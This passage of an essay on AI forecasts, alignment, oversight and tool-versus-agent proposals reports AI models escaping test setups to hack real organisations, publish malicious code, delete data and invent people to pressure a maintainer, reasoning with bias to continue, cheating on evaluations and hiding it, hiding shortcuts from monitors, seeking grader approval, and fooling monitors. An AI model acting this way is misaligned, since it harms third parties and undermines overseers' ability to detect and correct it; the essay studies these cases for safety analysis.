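The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecast sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. Its forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Mowshowitz, who quotes the forecast in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly below 50%.

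These forecasts have moved a long way in a year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model put the automation of coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*. A few months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but the project abandoned its 2034 date in less than a year, which makes such dates hard to plan around.

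METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new forecast, so the forecast is also not independent evidence that progress is speeding up. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 rather than 2, the forecast loses much of its support. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of research taste they did not measure improve equally fast.

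Other forecasts are less dramatic. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It adds that even fully automating AI research might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, for example if data runs short or if progress on work that can be checked doesn't carry over to other work.

No forecast of a particular year deserves much trust. But governing present-day AI before turning to superintelligence is safe only if superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in the next few years, and the 2026 evidence does not show this.

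### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this concerns only how quickly companies can invent better AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to use that product. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn by crashing would have endangered people.

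They use electricity as a model for adoption. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around a production line, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy. Electricity therefore had little visible effect on productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

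Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that only a few occupations, such as copywriters and translators, had lost a substantial number of jobs. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how quickly people are adopting AI now. Weak productivity growth also would not prove that AI is unimportant, since an economist who judged electricity by its first thirty years would have badly underestimated it.

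Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would far outdo trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a narrower kind of forecasting than predicting elections. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. That would be useful to an AI researcher, but it is little evidence of how well models can predict elections, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not compare the models with people.

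The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because a realistic experiment would have to let an AI talk people into something that harms them. Companies could learn something from records of real conversations, but they would first have to decide what each user's interests were. Neither prediction should reassure anyone much until researchers have tested it properly.

### A danger that starts inside a laboratory

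Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it, so they consider the speed at which methods improve much less important. That makes sense for job losses or a faulty medical program. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a program, for example, has that long to find its faults.

But the agents that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased models that no customer had adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor now admit they paid too little attention to what happens before release. IFP reports that the agents also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

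AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than anyone else does. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are all unreleased, according to The Indian Express. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy does not slow the research inside Anthropic. It could even increase the danger, because hospitals and banks would have weaker defences against any AI that escaped.

The best reply is that slow adoption leaves an AI with fewer ways to do damage in the outside world. If AI does not run the power grid, an escaped system has to break into the grid first. But so much already runs on ordinary computers that this may not be much of an obstacle. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

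Slow adoption would probably protect people better against extinction than against losing control of AI. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed them would soon have no electricity and no new chips. Until it had robots to replace them, it would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but that reason would not extend to letting them correct it or switch it off.

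## Whether methods for aligning and overseeing AI keep up with its abilities

If the danger can start inside a laboratory, safety depends heavily on how well the laboratory trains and monitors its own models. Each new model should be at least as well behaved and as easy to check as the last if the companies' methods improve as fast as the models do. If MIRI is right that the methods are falling behind, failures should become more serious or harder to notice, even while everyday behaviour improves.

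A simple count of failures cannot settle this, because the expected harm from each task depends on two things:

expected harm = chance of failure × damage per failure

If a new model fails a third as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm more than triples. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar case, in which Anthropic considered the model both its best aligned so far and its greatest alignment risk, partly because it could do more damage and its methods were harder for people to follow.

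### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real organisations' systems during tests. In the best known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

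All four happened in exercises that asked Claude to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that examine new packages. The repository removed the package within an hour.
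- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for the fictional one, which had a similar name. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abandon its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in July. It had connected the models to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to its report, which Willison quotes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted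 malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

Less is public about the other two companies. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari attributes Meta's incident to weak test environments and access controls.

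### Careless testing or misaligned models

Many security professionals blame the testers. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, a security company, calls the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI set up its exercises wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme approaches. No one had told the agents not to deceive people, either. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

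Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about how much weight to give those statements.

Its researchers showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real and reran the model from that point. It wrote more often that the target might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when the record stated explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then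 it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

They also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in bounds. The reminder worked well but wore off very quickly.

| Steps the model took after the reminder | Share of runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| one | 55% |
| two | 45% |
| three | 40% |
| no reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic concluded that its models were reckless and reasoned with bias, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

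AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Models from other companies made similar mistakes, though these were less pronounced.

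The comparison between models is the best evidence against blaming the tests alone. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four faced the same badly designed exercise, so the design cannot explain the difference. Misalignment explains much of what the models did once they reached real people, but they reached them because the testers were careless. A working barrier between the exercise and the internet could have prevented nearly all the harm.

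The misalignment was limited in kind. Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that Claude had tried to hide anything, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond its assignment. The OpenAI agents did cooperate and try to hide their actions, but their goal was just as ordinary. A model can still be dangerous if it can convince itself that it should continue.

The explanation that the testers were careless offers little reassurance, because they worked for or with some of the richest AI companies in the world and a government institute that specialises in this work. Safety will fail again if it depends on people never misconfiguring anything.

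### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built a simulation of its worst incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models also did best on a separate test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had not used in training. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the bias and may be part of the solution, although the company never found a single cause.

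Newer Claude models also attacked less in AISI's replay, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

Awareness could in principle explain all of it. Suppose that a new model has exactly the same tendency to attack as an old one that attacks 80% of the time, except that it holds back whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 62.5% of tests, researchers will see it attack in

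0.80 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.30

or 30% of runs, and its behaviour outside tests will not have improved at all.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks its victims are imaginary has less reason to hold back. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might therefore behave better in the real world than they did in the test. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings aren't real.

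The evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK AISI reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that, in simulations, Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on average and still get worse in a particular situation. For catastrophic risk, behavior in that situation may matter much more than the average.

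Two other AISI studies offer more encouraging evidence on whether more capable models behave worse. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that in July the institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online, but the stronger models did not cheat more than the weaker ones. AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. If so, better training can reduce it. When asked, however, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, which would seriously undermine the plan to use AI to align AI. It found no confirmed case of sabotage.

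### What training rewards

Three studies from the second half of 2026 help explain how a model's visible behaviour could improve while the reasons for it get worse.

The first was an accident in a training run at Google, which the company described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Developers often penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In this run, the penalty also reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working, because shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%.

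MIRI had warned of this effect, and Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A company that knows about this mistake can mostly avoid it. Google's released model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that gave it an incentive to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

When a model behaves well, it is normally hard to tell whether it is trying to help its user or to please whatever is grading it, since both lead to the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, separated the two aims. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted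 another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

This is the CoinRun problem in a language model, with the grader's approval in place of the end of the level. The run included no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently, and o3 is now an old model. Still, a model that optimizes for its grader's approval will seem perfectly aligned as long as the grader is watching and judges correctly, and neither is safe to assume once the model is smarter than the grader.

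On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that making the training more varied without using more computing power favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

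A rough example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company runs 10,000 training exercises, divided evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it has only 10. The strategy "work out what the grader wants and do that" has 10,000 chances either way, so it goes from having 10 times as many chances as any single-task trick to having 1,000 times as many. Real helpfulness also works on every kind of task, so variety might encourage it too. But variety doesn't favor either one over the other unless some exercises reward one and punish the other.

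Developers need variety in training because narrow training leaves gaps, as the Hugging Face agents showed. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, this usual remedy could encourage a different fault. But they predict this from a model of training, and researchers will have to test how strong the effect is in practice.

### Reading models and proving code

Interpretability has made progress since Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it could not yet expose a model that only appears aligned. Anthropic used two interpretability tools in its investigation of Mythos 5. One turns the model's internal activity into a paragraph of English, and the other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. Both gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed to be. Because the first tool can produce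 false descriptions and the second gives only single-word scores, Anthropic puts more trust in what the model wrote and in its answers to questions. This is awkward because the model is suspected of misleading people, or itself, in writing.

OpenAI now uses similar signals in its everyday monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes check a model's internal activity for warning patterns, other models then review its reasoning and actions, and people investigate the most serious alerts. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. During the original incident, the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

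A replay somewhat overstates how well the new system works, because its designers knew what had happened. A September incident was a fairer test, and it showed a large improvement in two months. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Monitors can still be fooled. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents, but a separate monitor that reviewed models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

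Mathematical proof is one form of checking that does not get weaker as AI gets stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing faults it found. One of the results guarantees that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. A computer checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, and a more capable AI can prove more.

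Formal proofs could make it much harder for an AI to break out of its container or hack into a hospital's computers. But a proof covers only the property that someone specified, and nobody knows how to specify that a model has good intentions. A proof also doesn't stop an AI from escaping through a connection that someone left open, which is how Claude got out in Anthropic's incidents.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

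Suppose that a superintelligence, or something close to it, passed every test its developers could think of. Statistics limits what they could conclude even if the tests were perfect. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

so after 10,000 tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A model that did a million tasks a day at that rate would fail 300 times a day. This hardly matters if it drafts a bad email, but it matters a great deal if one failure in some large number is an attempt to take control.

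The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will face later, which was not true even for the models of 2026. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because none combined mixed signals about what was real with an exercise that had no legitimate solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after testing, when staff were already using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. If tests of one model do not reliably predict how it will behave in use, they will predict the behaviour of a far more capable model even less well.

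A superintelligence might have a real chance to seize power, and no test can safely recreate that chance. People might also be unable to tell whether its actions were harmful. Investigators were able to work out what Mythos 5 had done because it used familiar types of attack and wrote explanations in readable English as it worked.

Some people instead concluded from weak tests that researchers exaggerate the danger. In 2025, AISI's own researchers criticised many experiments on scheming AI for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes. In the most famous experiment, researchers closed off Claude's other options until it tried to blackmail a fictional user. Aengus Lynch, who led that study, defended it as a deliberate demonstration of what could happen. The criticism applies much less to the evidence from 2026, because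 nobody designed the break-ins to make a model look bad, and the investigations that followed compared different conditions and models.

Imperfect tests are still worth having, though good and bad results are not equally informative. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that a model is aligned or misaligned. Say that an aligned model passes a certain test 90% of the time, and that a misaligned one passes 60% of the time because it often recognises the test. If the model passes, the chance that it is aligned rises from 50% to

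0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

but if it fails, the chance falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Carlsmith is right that good behaviour must count for something if bad behaviour does, but it can count for much less. If misaligned models became so good at recognising tests that they passed as often as aligned ones, passing would tell developers nothing. Making tests harder to recognise is therefore at least as useful as running more of them.

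### What would change minds

The view that the methods are keeping up would be harder to defend if a model passed every test before release and its developers then discovered, from its behaviour in ordinary use, that it had been hiding a goal all along. A series of new models that attack less in tests but cause more serious incidents outside them would also count heavily against this view. So would a grave incident with no milder ones before it, because both OpenAI's strategy and Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis depend on early warnings.

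Success at finding faults that a model is trying to hide would be the most persuasive result for someone who thinks the methods are failing. One group of researchers could secretly train bad goals into some models but not others, and a second group could try to identify the altered models. If the second group kept finding nearly all of them as models grew more capable, that would be good evidence that oversight was keeping pace. It would help even more to show that a model still behaved well when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Newer Claude models would pass a modest version of this second test if their lower rate of attacks persisted when they no longer suspected they were being watched.

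Yudkowsky and Soares would probably still not be satisfied, because every model in such an experiment would be too weak to overpower its testers. But they might reasonably become less confident if researchers used a theory of training to predict how several generations of stronger models would behave in new situations, published the predictions beforehand, and were right. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework is an early step in that direction, and its first clear prediction is unwelcome.

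## Whether narrower AI could bring the benefits without superintelligence

If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, people could build powerful AI tools instead. Many signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement want this. Hardin quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because controllable tools could bring AI's benefits more reliably.

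If Harari is right, the world would give up much less by prohibiting superintelligence than critics fear. It would lose only the benefits that require superintelligence, and would still get the medicines, software and discoveries that tools make possible. But "tool" is loosely defined, and the people who propose building tools disagree about what to remove from AI to make it safe.

### Many services instead of one agent

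People who discuss superintelligence often imagine a single agent that can learn anything, pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead describes a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job. One might translate documents and another design aircraft parts, while others develop and test new services. Together they could do whatever the single agent could do, including AI research, but no system would rewrite itself or pursue a goal of its own across all these jobs.

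Drexler removes the open-ended goal, because that is what gives an AI a reason to seek power. A superb translation service might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it delivers the text. If G is "translate this page", then once the page is finished,

P(G | running) = P(G | switched off)

and the system has no reason to resist being switched off. Money and influence would be of little use to it either.

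A limited job takes away most of an AI's reason to seize lasting power, but the AI can still do serious damage while completing it. The OpenAI agents in the 2026 break-ins had a limited assignment, and they hacked Hugging Face to finish it.

Drexler also expects services to check one another. One could propose a design while others, built separately, look for faults in it. Since 2019, however, companies have mostly trained one general-purpose model and adapted it to many jobs. This trend does not refute Drexler, since his services can have broad knowledge, but a designer and a critic that run on the same model may well share blind spots.

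Drexler's proposal would still produce superintelligence, at least as most people define it. The services would collectively outperform people at essentially everything, and a law against superintelligence might well ban them. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that services working together might behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that they would make it easier to build a dangerous agent on purpose.

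### Two properties out of three

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task. A general-purpose model that only answers questions is general and intelligent but leaves the decisions to its user. Aguirre would allow all of these, but would regulate systems with two of the properties more heavily than those with one.

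A system with all three properties at the level of the best human experts could replace people instead of helping them. Aguirre fears such systems would take over the economy and then the decisions that govern it, and he thinks much of this danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. He would limit the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. He would also hold developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm the system does even if they were not careless. A company could avoid that liability by leaving out one of the properties or by showing its system was safe.

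Aguirre admits that developers cannot adjust the three properties independently, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and intelligent system that people can't easily make autonomous.

His proposal has also become harder to carry out since he published it. In March 2025 he could describe the leading models as assistants that mostly left actions to people. By late 2026, companies were using such models as agents to write software and run experiments. Governments that adopted his plan now might have to remove abilities from existing products, which is usually harder than keeping them out of new ones.

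### Prediction without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would keep general intelligence and remove goals, along with nearly all ability to act. They call the result Scientist AI. It would have two parts:

1. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well.
2. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over those theories.

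Scientist AI is meant to avoid deception and self-preservation. Today's models begin by imitating human writing, so they can pick up people's habits of lying, flattering and protecting themselves. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence, and would distinguish the fact that someone wrote it from whether it is true. It would remember nothing between questions, so it could not carry a secret plan from one to the next. Its training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for changing the world.

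Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A published election forecast, for example, may change how people vote, and an AI might be able to choose between several forecasts that would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the AI predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

They would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that approves or blocks the actions of other AI systems. Suppose that an agent proposes an action and there are two ways to read the relevant safety rule. On the reading that is 90% likely to be right, the action is harmless. On the other, it has a 50% chance of causing serious harm. The guardrail would estimate the risk as

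0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

and block the action if its limit were 1%. A system that simply adopted the likelier reading would see no risk at all. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking, or the agent might find a way around it.

Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI is unlikely to develop a hidden agenda. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial probability, so a theory with ten extra bits of instructions for an agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without them. This argument applies to an ideal Scientist AI, but a real one would be a neural network that only approximates the ideal, and the approximation could go wrong. As of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised problems, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

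A user, or a simple program, could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system refuse dangerous requests, but someone who stole the system could leave out the second copy. They accept that technical measures would not be enough and that laws and treaties would also be needed.

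### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people to turn tool AIs into agents even if nobody had bad intentions. People rarely want advice for its own sake. They use a navigation app to get somewhere, and most would be happier if the car drove itself.

Keeping a person in charge also takes time. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step of a process can't reduce the total time below what the other steps take. In a one-hour job, for example, an AI might work for 54 minutes and a person might take six minutes to approve the result. The table shows what happens as the AI gets faster.

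| Speed of the AI's work | Time with approval | Time without approval | Advantage of skipping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| as now | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times faster | 6.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 12 times as fast |

As AI improves, a company gains more by removing the person. The person may also stop adding much. In chess tournaments that let people consult computers, the people at first improved the play, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

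Branwen adds that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

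This is true, but AlphaGo's actions were moves on a simulated board. Most of Branwen's other examples also take place inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to think about a problem. An AI can make such choices without a bank account or an internet connection. Drexler likewise separates the process that develops a service from the service people use. Scientist AI could suggest the real-world experiment likely to teach researchers the most, and people could decide whether to carry it out.

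But the separation has to work in practice, and in 2026 it repeatedly failed. Anthropic's models reached the live internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Training may also produce an agent when developers wanted a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

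An AI tool that stayed within its limits might still recommend removing them. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the owner has, including the AI. If its owner asked how to win a market, an honest and very capable tool might answer that the owner should put it in charge.

Drexler thinks there is surprisingly little competitive pressure to give AI control of strategy. A battle may require some decisions in seconds, but people could take their time over larger choices, using excellent options prepared by AI. Amdahl's law supports his view where another step takes much longer than human review, because removing the review would save little of the total time. A clinical trial takes years, for example, so a week of human review hardly delays a new drug. But in share trading or defence against cyberattacks,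 where seconds matter, waiting for human review could make the system useless.

Law can also change whether skipping approval saves a company money, because Aguirre's liability rules would make the resulting accidents much more expensive. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of disaster might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. He has been right so far about what companies would build, though they made that choice without the strict liability Aguirre wants. A policy of building tools would therefore need enforceable limits on agents, much as a prohibition would, but people might be more willing to accept those limits if they could still have most of the benefits.

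### What the successes needed

AlphaFold is the best example of what a narrow system can do. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Aguirre, training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. No plausible limit on training computation would have prevented AlphaFold from being built.

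But predicting protein shapes was an unusually suitable problem. The question was always the same, a program could score the answers, and biologists had already worked out more than 100,000 shapes for AlphaFold to learn from. Aguirre thinks developers could train a superhuman narrow system for nearly any well-defined task, but much valuable work is not well defined, and deciding what question to ask is often the hardest part.

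General-purpose models have done better on problems of that sort. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on such models. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Diagnosis is a single profession, but it requires conversation and knowledge of thousands of diseases. Epic's much narrower sepsis tool missed most cases, so a narrow system isn't necessarily more reliable.

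MAI-DxO did not need much autonomy to be useful. A hospital could let it recommend the next test and leave the ordering to a doctor. A general-purpose model also produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the communities maintaining Lean and its library Mathlib certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But an AI can write a proof and have a computer check it without any access to the outside world.

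Narrow systems might also have achieved these successes with the same investment, but nobody knows, because companies have put most of their money into general-purpose models. The table therefore gives only a rough judgment of what different benefits require.

| Benefit | Needs a general-purpose model? | Must act without approval? | Needs more than 2026 abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | no | no | no |
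| Diagnosing illness | probably | no | no |
| Proving theorems | probably | only inside a sealed computer | no, for many theorems |
| Driving | no | yes | no |
| Curing most major diseases | probably | rarely | unknown |
| Stopping a hostile superintelligence | probably | probably | probably |

Driving is the clearest case for autonomy, since a car cannot wait for someone to approve every turn. A self-driving car does not need to be able to write software or run a company, although Aguirre notes that driving safely takes a surprising amount of knowledge about the world.

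### What tools might not provide

The main uncertainty is about medicine. Drexler sees no clear technical advantage in giving biomedical research to one general agent instead of many specialised systems. Aguirre wants to give powerful tools to the millions of existing scientists, and argues that the world "may lose surprisingly little" by doing so. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback.

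He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. This is only one economist's guess, but the models of 2026 are far more capable, and most hospitals and businesses have barely begun to use what they can do. Progress against some diseases may still depend on ideas that neither people nor these models can reach. No one can tell in advance how many diseases are like this, so we don't know how much medicine would lose without superintelligence.

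Better tools could also make superintelligence harder to avoid. An AI that designs good experiments for biologists can probably help design them for AI researchers, and Drexler expects the AI services he proposes to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues list helping to build safe superintelligence as one use of Scientist AI. They would use it to find out whether safe superintelligence is possible, since an AI with goals of its own might give dishonest advice about its successor.

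They want one for defence. If a hostile group or government built a dangerous superintelligence despite a treaty, people might need a safe one that could act quickly enough to stop it. Drexler is more hopeful that security services with far more computing power could do this under human direction. Either way, people would need that defence because somebody else might build a superintelligence, so they would need it less if states could reliably prevent one another from doing so.

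## Whether rules for present-day AI also prepare for superintelligence

Governing present-day AI first might also help a government prepare for superintelligence, because the only regulators with experience enforcing limits on AI are those who deal with the systems in use now. An agency that inspects loan-scoring programs and chatbots acquires staff, legal powers and working habits that it could later use on something more dangerous. How well this prepares the agency depends largely on whether its rules cover unreleased models as well as products on the market, since the worst incidents of 2026 began during tests.

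### Europe's AI Act

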